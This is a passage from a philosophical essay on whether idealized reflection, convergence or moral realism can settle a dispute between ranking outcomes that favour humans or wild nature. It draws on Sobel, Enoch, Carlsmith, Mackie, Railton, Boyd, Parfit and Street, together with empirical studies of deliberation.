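Yudkowsky also warned against using the idea in ordinary life. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's deeper wishes over Fred's protests. An official who told the villagers around Chitwan that they would support the park if better informed would deserve the same suspicion, even if the official were right.

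### Whether one mind can take in every life

In the 1990s, several philosophers, including Connie Rosati and Sobel, argued that nobody could be informed enough for these theories to work. To compare two lives properly, a person needs to know what each is like from the inside, and what a life is like depends partly on who is living it. Rosati pointed out that the traits that let someone appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. If she must change her character to appreciate each life, it is unclear why her final verdict should have authority over the person she was at the start.

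Sobel gave the example of a first kiss. To choose the best of her possible first kisses, a person would have to experience each of them, but after the first she could no longer experience one as somebody who had never kissed anyone. Similarly, a biologist who has spent years tracking tigers can't know the forest the way a farmer who has only ever feared them does.

One possible solution is to let her live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But a person who suddenly remembered a thousand lives would be in such a strange condition that we would have little reason to trust her first reactions. A less demanding standard might be better. Williams required only that a person have no relevant false beliefs, and Lewis required an accurate imagination, not knowledge of every truth. These standards are more realistic for someone choosing between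 two careers than for someone choosing between H and P, which each contain billions of human lives and a great many animal ones.

The planet-first person can also object that acquainting people with lives teaches them a lot about beings that have experiences. A river has none, so the method can show only what the river is like for those who see it or drink from it. Someone who went through the process might end up favoring people and animals because it showed her their lives most vividly. Adding scientific knowledge about rivers would partly correct this, but somebody would have to decide how vividly to present it.

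Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of a person's own good, although he says they face several serious objections he has not answered.

### Why idealize at all

Even if someone could be fully informed, we might ask why her wishes should settle anything. The philosopher David Enoch, a moral realist, asked this in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He noted that it makes sense to check a watch's batteries before relying on it, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time simply *were* whatever your watch showed, the watch could not be wrong and checking would be pointless. Theorists who idealize desires usually deny that there is any independent truth about value for desires to get right, so Enoch asked what reason they have to idealize them.

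He saw a dilemma for them. If value depends on people's attitudes, the natural choice is their actual attitudes, but then Williams's man who mistakes petrol for gin has a good reason to drink the petrol. Idealized attitudes give more sensible answers, but the obvious reason for trusting them is that informed, reflective people are better at detecting values that exist independently of anyone's attitudes, and that is a realist view.

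Lewis had offered another reason, that we already deliberate this way. When we aren't sure whether something is worth having, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replied that we do this because we believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is something to find out. He conceded that his objection does not apply to philosophers who openly propose to revise our concept of value instead of describing it. Sobel points out that many of the leading idealizers, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, had offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

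Sobel's own answer is that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. He compares idealization to testing which ice cream somebody likes best. The tester might have her rinse her mouth between samples, keep her equally hungry each time, and vary the order of the flavors. He can plan this without knowing which flavor she will prefer or believing that one is correct. The precautions ensure that she responds to the ice cream and not to leftover toothpaste. Likewise, a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are badly matched, wants the marriage she imagines and not the one she would get. Informed desires therefore do track a truth, in the ordinary sense that they reflect what the options would be like.

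This seems a good answer to Enoch, and it makes idealization useful in disputes about nature. A planet-first person may picture P as clear rivers and quiet forests and forget that malaria once kept settlers out of Chitwan, while a humans-first person may picture H without noticing how much of what he enjoys would be gone. On Sobel's account, neither yet has a preference about the real outcome.

Better information does much less to settle a dispute between two people who both know exactly what H, M and P contain, because they have no misunderstanding to correct. A theorist who wants these two to agree has to change something besides their information, perhaps by making them more compassionate or more humble. This raises Enoch's question again, because it is hard to justify choosing those traits without already having a view about where they should lead. Enoch rejected Sobel's defense in a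 rejoinder called *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Some philosophers would drop the ideal self. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, criticizes Marko Jurjako, who holds that a person's reasons come from her own desires and uses a process of idealization to determine which of those reasons are decisive. Reitsma thinks a simpler desire-based theory can do this without idealization. If he is right, Enoch's objection no longer applies, but the hope of agreement is also lost, because planet-first and humans-first people start from different desires.

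### Too many ideal selves

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has been drawn to this view of value himself, raises three further problems for it: circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

The circularity appears when we try to distinguish improving a person from merely changing her. Brainwashing, like reflection, can leave someone with coherent values that she is glad to have. The nonmoral facts alone don't tell us how much weight reflection should give to consistency and how much to a strong feeling that conflicts with her other values. We could go by her present views about how to reflect, but she may be torn about that too, or may later think those views were wrong. If we instead go by the views about reflection she would hold after being improved, we already need to know which changes count as improvements.

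Requiring that she approve of the process once it is over also doesn't help much, because a process that turned her into a fanatic for either H or P would leave her grateful for it.

Even if everyone agreed on the general kind of reflective process, it would not determine a single answer. Suppose a student plans to spend one year with poor families near Chitwan and another alone in a remote forest. The first year may shape what she notices during the second. She could end up humans-first in one order and planet-first in the other, even though she would learn the same facts either way.

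She would then have at least two ideal selves, and probably a great many, each as informed and coherent as the rest. We could let them vote, but even when the voters are versions of one person, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. We could pick the ideal self most similar to her actual self. That has some appeal, since her present values are the ones she cares about, but we turned to idealization because those values might rest on mistakes. Or she could decide which ideal self to listen to, but then her own decision, rather than her ideal selves, would settle the matter.

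Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion from a worry about passivity. If a person thinks her values are whatever an ideal version of her would choose, she is always waiting for someone else's verdict. The ideal version can't wait in the same way, because what she would value under ideal conditions is whatever she values now, so at some point she has to make up her mind. Carlsmith thinks it is better for people to treat their imagined selves as advisers. If a planet-first person learned that most of her better-informed selves would choose H, she should take that very seriously, but she could still decline to follow them.

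Idealization can still help in clear cases, just as some people are plainly bald even though "bald" has no exact boundary. If nearly every plausible way of improving a person would lead her to reject some outcome, she has a good reason to reject it now. Probably very few of anyone's ideal selves would choose a world with neither people nor wildlife. But like unanimity, this method gives only a partial ranking, which may still leave H, M and P unranked.

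### Whether reflection would bring people together

One reason to expect people's views to converge is that they already agree on a lot. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and autonomy. Many moral disputes also turn out to be about facts, as when two people disagree about legalizing euthanasia because they expect different consequences. And over the last few centuries, opinion in much of the world has moved against slavery and toward democracy and women's rights. If reflection removed the remaining errors, people might agree even more.

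*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, finds this case weak. It supposes that advanced AI has made people vastly richer and able to reflect far more than anybody can today, and asks whether most people with power would then come to see what makes the future good and want to bring it about.

Their first doubt is that many of the goods people agree on are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want good hospitals. But as their power to shape lives grows, the first will aim for something like constant bliss, perhaps with hardly any preferences left, and the second will think that a poor sort of life. Similarly, someone who puts humans first wants clean rivers for drinking water, and someone who puts the planet first wants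 them for the fish. They can campaign together against a polluting factory, but they will disagree when somebody proposes a dam.

Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A change like that shows that people can come to share a view, but not that reflection led them to it.

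Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have so far done very little moral reflection. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be near each other whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

This comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers toward the same place. Two people who start in different valleys but head for the same mountain will end up closer together. Realists who think that careful thought tends to reveal moral facts, and people who share Smith's view of what rationality requires, will expect reflection to bring people's views closer in the same way. So the comparison shows why present agreement is weak evidence of later agreement, but it doesn't show that people will drift apart.

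Forethought argues that if there are moral facts, people are more likely to end up with the same beliefs, but the truth may strike them as alien. They might avoid learning it, or learn it and not act on it, just as many people who believe they should give more to charity don't. Forethought also argues that if there are no moral facts, nothing guarantees that people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting will reach the same conclusions. Even two people who decided that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

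That last example matters more for Moorhouse and MacAskill's question than for the choice among H, M and P. They believe that only a narrow range of futures is close to the best possible, so small differences in values can lead to much worse futures. Two people could disagree about the finest kind of pleasure and still agree that H is better than P. But the planet-first person and the humans-first person already disagree at this broad level, so their views would have to move closer together, not just avoid moving further apart.

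According to the essay, our judgment of moral progress is partly circular. History shaped the values we use to judge it, so naturally the trend looks like improvement to us. The trend may also have been one contingent development that might have gone another way if China had industrialized first. Or liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies or made trade easier, in which case they could stop spreading once conditions change.

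Even real progress may have depended mostly on those who had been wronged speaking up for themselves, which won't help with the progress that remains. Enslaved people, workers and women argued, protested and went on strike. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that chickens can't do this, although people slaughter some 200 million of them a day. Rivers and species can't either. If this is how past progress came about, a planet-first person has little reason to expect people to come round to her view, and others have little reason to treat people's failure to do so as evidence against it.

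Better advice may not help if people don't want it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would reject the conclusions of a much more reflective self, or would accept only a kind of reflection that could never overturn certain starting beliefs. Their examples of such beliefs include environmentalism and an overwhelming concern for biological humans, which come close to the two sides in this dispute. Smith could correctly answer that a person who shields a belief from reflection isn't fully rational, so her refusal is no evidence of what fully rational people would want. But then nobody can test his prediction by watching how actual people respond to good arguments, and the past agreements he relied on can't support it either.

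These points are a good reason not to count on convergence, but a weaker reason to rule it out, since nobody has observed people reflecting for nearly as long as these theories describe. Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in trade between people who still disagree.

### What happens when people deliberate

Political scientists have watched people reflect for a few hours or days. One of them, James Fishkin, devised the *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, talks in small groups with a moderator, questions experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies used the method to consult their customers. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

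That is a large shift toward agreement on an environmental question, but participants could have made it without changing their values. Someone who cared only about human beings would have had a reason to pay for renewable energy if she learned that wind power cost less, or that coal smoke harmed more people, than she had thought.

In other settings, discussion has pushed people apart. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, reports an experiment with 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed three issues, including an international treaty on global warming, in small groups with others from their own city. Members of the same group moved closer together, so a study of only one city would have found convergence. But the Boulder groups became more favorable to the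 treaty and the Colorado Springs groups more hostile.

The Colorado groups were like-minded and lacked the briefings and moderators of a deliberative poll, which may explain the difference. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues later examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, drawn from 21 deliberative polls. They found that group members didn't routinely become more alike or more extreme. So well-run discussion seems to avoid the worst group pressures, but it doesn't reliably produce agreement.

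A smaller study deals more directly with the conflict between nature and people. In 2000, twelve residents of Far North Queensland, Australia, spent four days as a citizens' jury on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Simon Niemeyer found that the jurors moved toward options that protected the forest (*Deliberation in the Wilderness*, 2004). He thought that symbolic claims had dominated the public debate but influenced the jurors less once they looked into the details. With only twelve jurors, the study is more an illustration than a measurement, and the details they examined included how much the road actually helped the people who lived nearby.

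Experiments with philosophical arguments are a better test of whether reasoning changes values. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,143 university students to read and discuss either an argument against eating meat or one about giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the students in the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group. Campus restaurant receipts showed that meat fell from 52% to 45% of the meat group's purchases and stayed level in the charity group, which suggests that some students also changed what they ate.

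One class meeting changed the views of a noticeable minority, but most of the meat group still did not accept the conclusion. A lifetime of such arguments might persuade many more, or it might not, because the students who were easiest to persuade may have changed first. The students also heard mainly one side, so the result doesn't show what they would have concluded after also hearing an equally good argument for eating meat.

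Studies like these can refute the claims that discussion never changes people's values enough to affect their behavior and that it always brings people together. We can't learn much from them about ideal reflection, which would last far longer and be free of group pressure and factual error. To test premise 1 more closely, researchers would have to give people on both sides the same description of H, M and P, check that they believed it, and ask for their rankings before and after several days of argument. If the rankings still differed, ignorance of the facts would no longer explain the difference well, though the participants could always say they needed more time.

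## What moral disagreement shows, and how realists answer

If researchers ran that experiment, and planet-first and humans-first people still ranked H, M and P differently after several days of argument, many observers would conclude that there is no right ranking. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the best-known argument from disagreement for that conclusion in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Moral realists have several replies, but some are weaker against the planet-first person than they are in general.

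### Mackie's inference

Mackie, an error theorist, did not think that disagreement by itself disproves objective values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* presents his argument as an inference to the best explanation. In outline:

1. Moral views vary enormously, and moral disputes are unusually hard to settle.
2. Perhaps this is because there are objective moral facts and some cultures have poorer access to them than others.
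3. Or perhaps it is because people's moral views reflect the ways of life they take part in.
4. Ways of life explain the variation better than poor access does.
5. So we have some reason to doubt that there are objective moral facts.

Mackie's example was monogamy. If one culture approves of it and another doesn't, a realist seems to have to say that one of them discovered a truth about marriage that the other missed. Mackie thought it more likely that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity* quotes him as writing that variations in moral codes "are more readily explained by the hypothesis that they reflect ways of life". Scientists disagree too, but Mackie attributed this to speculation on thin evidence, which he didn't think explained moral disagreement.

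Mackie's explanation fits some of the conflict over nature. WildCRU found that people who live among elephants give humans more priority than distant city dwellers do. The explanation fits Graber less well, since plenty of Californians presumably lived much as he did and would have hated his review. Mackie's answer was that people who break with their own society usually extend rules they already hold, in ways they think consistency requires. A planet-first person might have started with kindness to people, then extended it to animals and then to rivers.

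### How much people disagree

Step 1 is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), the anthropologists Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behavior, including helping relatives, returning favors, being brave and respecting other people's property. They could tell whether people considered the behavior good or bad in 962 cases, and in 961 of those people considered it good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where openly stealing from someone could be admirable because it showed dominance.

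That is a striking amount of agreement, but the study recorded only whether people approved of each behavior, not how they ranked the behaviors. Two societies can both admire loyalty to kin and fairness to strangers and still disagree about how a judge should treat a brother who is on trial. The study also covered no behaviors that concern nature.

Realists can take the result as a sign that objective values are very general principles, which different societies apply to different circumstances. Mackie foresaw this reply and thought it only partly successful. He argued that people often condemn something because it immediately repels them, and look for a principle behind the reaction only later, if at all.

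Surveys over time seem to give Mackie more support. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analyzed World Values Survey data collected from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that national values had grown further apart overall. The gap widened most on questions of tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighboring countries became more alike, which is what we would expect if people absorb their values from those around them. But these are national averages of what people told interviewers, and they don't show whether people would still disagree if they shared factual beliefs.

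*Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, in which 1,785 philosophers took part. Of those who answered the question about moral realism, 62% accepted or leaned toward realism and 26% toward anti-realism. On a more detailed question, 32% favored naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. The survey did not define "moral realism", and some constructivists may have chosen it. Because the survey measures professional opinion, mostly in the English-speaking world, it can't show that Mackie was wrong, only that most philosophers, who have generally heard of his argument, have not found it decisive.

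### Removing the mistakes

Realists often answer Mackie by pointing out that many moral disputes rest on factual mistakes, bias or self-interest. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, suggests that if people agreed about everything nonmoral, including religion, almost all disagreement about ordinary moral questions would disappear. Class interest also explains some moral disagreement. The doctrine that kings rule by divine right served the interests of kings and aristocrats, so its popularity in the sixteenth century is not evidence against there being a fact about who should rule.

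Railton goes further and says where we should expect disagreement if realism is true. People should agree early about theft, violence and broken promises, because almost everyone can suffer from them and gains from a rule against them. They should agree late, if at all, about slavery, caste and what we owe to strangers, because powerful people gain from the wrong answer. The findings of Curry and his colleagues fit the prediction about early agreement. But they also fit Mackie's view, since any lasting way of life needs rules against theft.

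Richard Brandt, whose theory of informed desire appeared among the five formulas, looked for a moral disagreement that did not rest on a disagreement about facts. While studying Hopi communities in Arizona in the 1940s, he learned that children there sometimes caught birds and played with them so roughly that they broke the birds' legs or pulled off their wings. Many adults saw little wrong with this. Brandt asked whether they thought that birds felt no pain, or that the birds would be rewarded after death. He found no such belief and concluded, with some hesitation, that his basic attitude differed from theirs. Critics have reasonably doubted that a visitor could rule out every relevant difference in belief, but the same doubt applies to anyone who claims that there must be a hidden factual mistake.

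Very little of this reply applies to the planet-first person as the argument describes her. She and the humans-first person both know what H, M and P contain. Self-interest can't explain her ranking, because she would be poorer and sicker in P. It is more likely to have distorted the judgment of the humans-first person, who belongs to the species that H benefits. A realist could still suspect the planet-first person of disliking people or failing to imagine hunger vividly enough, and that may be true of some actual planet-first people. But if the realist's only evidence that she is mistaken is that she disagrees, he has assumed what he needed to show.

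So removing mistakes would probably shrink the disagreement over nature a good deal but not end it. Boyd can accept this, because he said "almost all" and was writing about ordinary moral practice, which seldom involves choosing a whole world.

### If the disagreement remains

A disagreement that survives every correction still doesn't disprove moral realism, because a fact can exist without any procedure for finding it. There was an exact number of tigers in 1900, though we can't find out now what it was. In a stricter example, the British mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Yet each program does one or the other. If outcomes were like this, no method would rank them all correctly, but premise 2 would still be false.

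Mackie could grant this. He was asking which view better explains moral disagreement, and a fact that nobody can find doesn't explain why people hold the moral beliefs they do. The example shows that realism could be true despite the disagreement, but it isn't evidence that realism is true.

The American philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau raises a different problem for arguments from disagreement in *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003). Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about free will, the existence of God and the nature of the mind. If lasting disagreement among intelligent and informed people showed that a question had no objective answer, these questions would have none. The same would be true of the question of moral realism itself, on which the PhilPapers respondents split 62 to 26. Someone who rejects realism because people disagree about morality would then have to say that her rejection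 isn't objectively correct.

That is a serious problem for simply inferring from disagreement that there is no fact. Mackie's version partly escapes it because he explained moral disagreement by people's different ways of life, which don't obviously explain why two colleagues in one department disagree about free will. But the same explanation doesn't obviously work for moral disagreements between such colleagues, such as one about tigers. The more similar the upbringings of the planet-first and humans-first people, the less this explanation supports Mackie's argument.

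Moral disagreement may threaten our claims to moral knowledge more than the existence of moral truth. Sidgwick thought that if another person denies something I find self-evident, and I have no more reason to suspect an error in his mind than in my own, I should at least suspend judgment for now. On this view, a humans-first person who meets an equally careful planet-first person should stop claiming to know that H is better than P, even if it is. Enoch, in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2009), replies that I may not have to treat someone as equally reliable about morality if I think she gets important moral questions wrong. This is hard to avoid in practice, since we assess people's moral judgment partly by their conclusions, but each side can use the same reply against the other.

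### Facts about human needs

Even if realism survives, the humans-first person isn't necessarily right. A realist's view of H and P should depend on what she thinks moral facts are.

Naturalists think moral facts are natural facts, the kind scientists or historians could study. Railton first explains what is good for a person as what a fully informed version of her would want her to want, as with Lonnie and the milk. He then explains what is morally right as what it would be rational to approve of if everyone affected counted equally and whoever was choosing had full and vivid information.

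Railton thought people could learn about both by trial and error. In his story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He later buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and starts to recover. After a few such trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, although he may never learn that he was dehydrated. Societies can learn similarly. When a society ignores a group's interests, the group has a reason for discontent, and if its members can organize, they will press for rules that take more account of them. Railton did not expect steady progress. Plantation slavery in the Americas, for example, began late in history and lasted for centuries. He also saw that children and future generations cannot organize, so their interests count only if other people identify with them, and the same is true of tigers.

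On this account, H looks right and P looks wrong, at least if the individuals affected are all human. Graber would be mistaken, though not necessarily irrational, since Railton allows that a rational person may have no reason to do what is right. But the planet-first person will ask why only human interests count. Railton calls his standpoint impartial "yet human", and in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), which reprints the article, he describes the value he means as something that "exists only because humans do". He could include tigers but not rivers, because tigers have interests and rivers don't, even if it is odd to ask what a fully informed tiger would want for itself.

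The account could still favor P in some populations. If people's fully informed selves cared more about wild rivers than about their own comfort, wild rivers would be among the things that satisfy their interests. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) classifies Railton's theory of a person's good as anti-realist for this kind of reason, since the theory makes what is good for someone depend on what she would want when informed. If Street is right, part of this naturalist case against Graber rests on human wants.

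Boyd ties goodness to needs instead. He compares "good" with "healthy". No single property makes someone healthy, but several usually go together because each helps sustain the others. Boyd thinks moral goodness is a similar cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as food and medicine, friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. In moderation these goods support one another, and customs of mutual respect or democratic institutions help keep them together. An act or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or whatever holds them together. Good car design is similar. Economy, comfort and performance conflict if a designer pushes any of them to the limit, but a good designer balances them and then improves the technology so that the car can have more of each.

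This theory gives a planet-first person some support, but not the kind she wants. If people need wild places for rest, art or a sense of proportion, then losing most of them is a real loss, and an outcome like M might serve the whole cluster better than one with many comfortable people but no wild places. Researchers could investigate whether this is so. But a river's survival for its own sake isn't a human need, so it isn't part of the cluster.

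Boyd also expects some moral questions to have no answer. When one species evolves into another, a biologist who insisted on assigning every intermediate population to one or the other would misdescribe nature. "Good" can have borderline cases for the same reason, particularly in the artificial examples that philosophers invent, and H, M and P are artificial.

Boyd's main difficulty is that his theory may imply that we and the planet-first person don't disagree at all. He holds, roughly, that a word refers to whatever regulates its use over time. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a problem for this view in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. In a version that fits the present case, we discover a community whose use of "good" has always been regulated by the health of ecosystems. By Boyd's account, their word refers to ecosystem health and ours to human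 flourishing. So when they say "P is good" and we say "P is not good", we can both be right and do not disagree, just as two people do not disagree if one says a river bank is muddy and the other says a savings bank is clean. But we plainly do disagree, because they want to bring P about and think we should help.

Boyd can answer that no such community exists. Translators recognize moral words in a foreign language by their connection with human benefit and harm, and Graber learned the word "good" from the same sort of people as everyone else. Graber's claim is therefore meaningful and, on Boyd's theory, false. But it would then be false because of an accident in the history of a word, which seems a poor reason to prefer H.

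David Brink, another naturalist, proposed that moral words refer to whatever properties people need in order to justify characters, actions and institutions to one another. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) objects that this commits Brink to anti-realism about truth. His proposal would in any case leave the central question open, because the humans-first person may refuse to accept a river's flourishing as a justification for hunger, and the planet-first person may refuse to accept anything less as a justification for losing the river.

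### Facts that no science could find

Non-naturalists deny that moral facts are natural facts. They don't have to define goodness by human needs, so on their view someone who puts the planet first could be literally right. Moore, a non-naturalist, judged that a beautiful world would be better than a heap of filth even if nobody could ever see either.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that there are truths about reasons that are not about the natural world and that we recognize by thinking, somewhat as we recognize mathematical truths. He hoped that nearly everyone would accept the same basic truths under ideal conditions. He admitted that if we had strong reasons to expect deep conflict even then, it would be hard to maintain that we can recognize such truths. The imagined experiment therefore matters more to Parfit than to Railton. If the two sides never agreed, Parfit would have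 to explain why one side couldn't recognize a truth that the other could, even under ideal conditions.

In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch argues for what he calls robust realism from the way we handle conflicts. If two friends want to spend an afternoon together, and one prefers a film while the other prefers tennis, neither can reasonably insist on getting her way just because the preference is hers. They should flip a coin, take turns or find something else to do. But if they must disarm a bomb and disagree about which wire to cut, flipping a coin seems a bad idea. If one of them has good grounds for thinking that it's the blue wire, she should stand her ground. Enoch thinks that serious moral disagreements are more like the one about the bomb. If moral judgments only reported preferences, we would have to treat every moral disagreement like the one about the film, and that would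 sometimes be wrong.

The planet-first person can use this argument. If her ranking is a preference, she should be prepared to compromise with everyone else, but if it is a judgment about what matters, she may be entitled to hold out for P, just as opponents of slavery were entitled to refuse a compromise. The humans-first person is entitled to hold out for H on the same terms. Enoch's argument gives both of them a reason to think the dispute has an answer, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

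In *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014), Shafer-Landau and Terence Cuneo try to list moral truths that nobody who understands the words could reject, such as that killing people for fun is wrong, at least if nothing outweighs the wrong. They think these are conceptual truths about beings like us in a world like ours. Their list is a strong candidate for an objective minimum, but the planet-first person can accept all of it, because none of it settles how to weigh people's welfare against wild nature.

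Non-naturalism is therefore more compatible with P than naturalism is, but it offers less explanation of how to find out. Rolston's confidence in the tigers might be knowledge or an error he had no way to detect.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

A realist can also hold that both sides are wrong. Pluralists think there are several basic values, perhaps including human welfare and wild nature, with no common unit for measuring them. Sometimes one option is still clearly better. Otherwise, the options may be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

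It isn't obvious how two things could fail to be equal if neither is better. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and other philosophers test whether such things are equal by slightly improving one of them. Suppose neither H nor P is better than the other, and let H⁺ be H with one more good hospital.

1. H⁺ ≻ H, because the hospital is an improvement.
2. If H and P were equally good, H⁺ would also be better than P.
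3. H⁺ is not better than P, because one hospital is too little to settle a choice between whole worlds.
4. So H and P are not equally good.

If two piles of sand weigh exactly the same, adding a single grain to one makes it heavier than the other. If adding a hospital makes no such difference, H and P aren't equal in the way the piles are. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", which she considers a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. John Broome thinks it more likely that "better" is vague, so it is indeterminate whether H is better than P.

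Whichever description is right, the values aren't completely beyond comparison. If all people lost under P was that a few of them caught a later train, hardly anyone who values nature at all would still prefer H. As the loss grows, the comparison at some stage becomes unclear, and incommensurability applies to those unclear cases.

If H and P belong there, step 4 is true, but for a reason its defenders didn't have in mind. No method picks out *the* right outcome, because there isn't one. Premise 2 is still false as it stands, since the facts privilege a partial ranking that leaves H and P unranked. Both Graber's claim that a river outweighs a billion people and the claim that people always come first would be overstatements.

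This is a very good description of someone torn between tigers and villagers. It is less persuasive as a description of the two people in the dispute, who each find the comparison easy and reach opposite conclusions. A pluralist has to tell both of them that they are overconfident, and her evidence is largely that she finds the choice hard herself.

### Street's dilemma

Street's argument, unlike Mackie's, would threaten realism even if everyone agreed about morality. It starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. She presents the evolutionary account as informed speculation, and her conclusions depend on it being roughly right.

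Creatures that were drawn to danger or attacked their own young left few descendants. This helps explain why people nearly everywhere think they have reasons to survive, look after their children and return favors. Natural selection worked mainly on simpler tendencies that we share with other animals, such as chimpanzees' readiness to help those that have groomed them. Those tendencies then influenced the judgments people made once they could talk and reflect. If we had evolved more like lions, in which males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would probably have different views about infanticide.

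Street asks realists how this history is related to the moral truths they believe in, which are supposed to hold whatever anyone values. If there is no relation, selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. That would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry you. You might arrive, but only by luck. She thinks reflection can't correct for this, because we reflect by testing some of our values against others, and evolution influenced them all.

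The realist can say instead that selection favored ancestors who grasped moral truths. Parfit once suggested that we may have been selected for our ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were selected for speed. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with a simpler one. On the simpler one, people who thought they should feed their children fed them and so had more surviving descendants, which explains the belief whether or not it is true. Overlooking a non-natural moral fact doesn't harm an animal the way failing to notice a fire can. The tracking account also has trouble explaining widespread tendencies that many of us now reject, such as favoring our own group over outsiders.

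Street's examples of judgments that people could have made but generally don't include one close to the present dispute, that "plants are more valuable than human beings". Evolution easily explains why this judgment is rare, because ancestors who acted on it would have been less likely to survive and reproduce. The same reasoning explains why most people find it obvious that a human life matters more than a forest.

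Undermining a belief is different from refuting it. Even if natural selection would have given a planet-first person's opponent his belief whether or not it was true, that doesn't show that he is wrong. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates the difference with a case based on one of Richard Joyce's. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that somebody gave you a pill that causes this belief. You should stop being confident, but you have not learned that the belief is false. One species of baobab does in fact grow wild there. The planet-first person's own judgment also doesn't become more credible just because evolution would not have favored it. The same is true of another judgment on Street's list, that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

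The planet-first person has the same kind of brain as her opponent. Her love of clear water and green valleys may come from her ancestors' need to find good places to live. If Street's argument succeeds against realism, it removes the support for both rankings.

### How realists reply to Street

Enoch accepts that moral truths didn't cause our moral beliefs and offers another explanation of why the two might match. Selection gave us a tendency to value what helps us survive, so if survival is at least somewhat good, many of our values will be roughly correct. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation, because survival explains both why the beliefs arose and why they are true.

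Critics object that Enoch assumes a moral belief, that survival is good, when the question was whether we are justified in holding such beliefs. He can answer that nobody can defend the reliability of eyesight without relying on something they have seen. This is a reasonable defense of moral knowledge in general, but it does not support ranking H over P. The planet-first person agrees that human survival is somewhat good, and humanity survives in P. She disagrees about how much human welfare matters compared with everything else, and we would expect a tendency to value our own survival to bias us about that.

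Another reply is that debunking arguments would undermine too many of our beliefs. Evolution also influenced our senses, our logic and our habits of inference, and few people want to give those up. Street defends ordinary perception on the grounds that we know why seeing fires and predators accurately helped our ancestors survive. Abstract beliefs, including philosophical ones, are harder to defend this way. Dale and Saad note that constructivism, which Street prefers to realism, is itself a claim about the nature of morality. If evolution could have misled us about morality, it could have misled us about that claim too.

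Naturalists have an easier time, at least at first. If goodness consists of facts about human needs, our ancestors had good reason to notice it, as Boyd points out. Few naturalists have pursued the connection with biology, although Bloomfield (2023), in *Function, Fitness, Flourishing*, names Boyd, Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser as exceptions. Street replies that the problem then arises for the naturalists' account of goodness itself. Noticing what people needed would have helped our ancestors, but that doesn't show that goodness *is* the satisfaction of those needs. This is the central issue for a planet-first person, who agrees that evolution made us good at noticing hunger but wants to know why that should make hunger the standard for what is good.

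Some philosophers use debunking arguments selectively. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine the case for partiality toward ourselves but not Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence, because natural selection would hardly have favored equal concern for strangers. They think we grasp the axiom by reason. François Jaquet argues that favoring our own species comes from the same tribal tendencies as other kinds of group bias. If he is right, the humans-first person can't defend her ranking just by saying it feels obvious. But she could still base it on people's capacity to think and plan, and someone who gave up favoring humans might care equally about every sentient animal rather than put rivers first.

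### Which values to give an AI system

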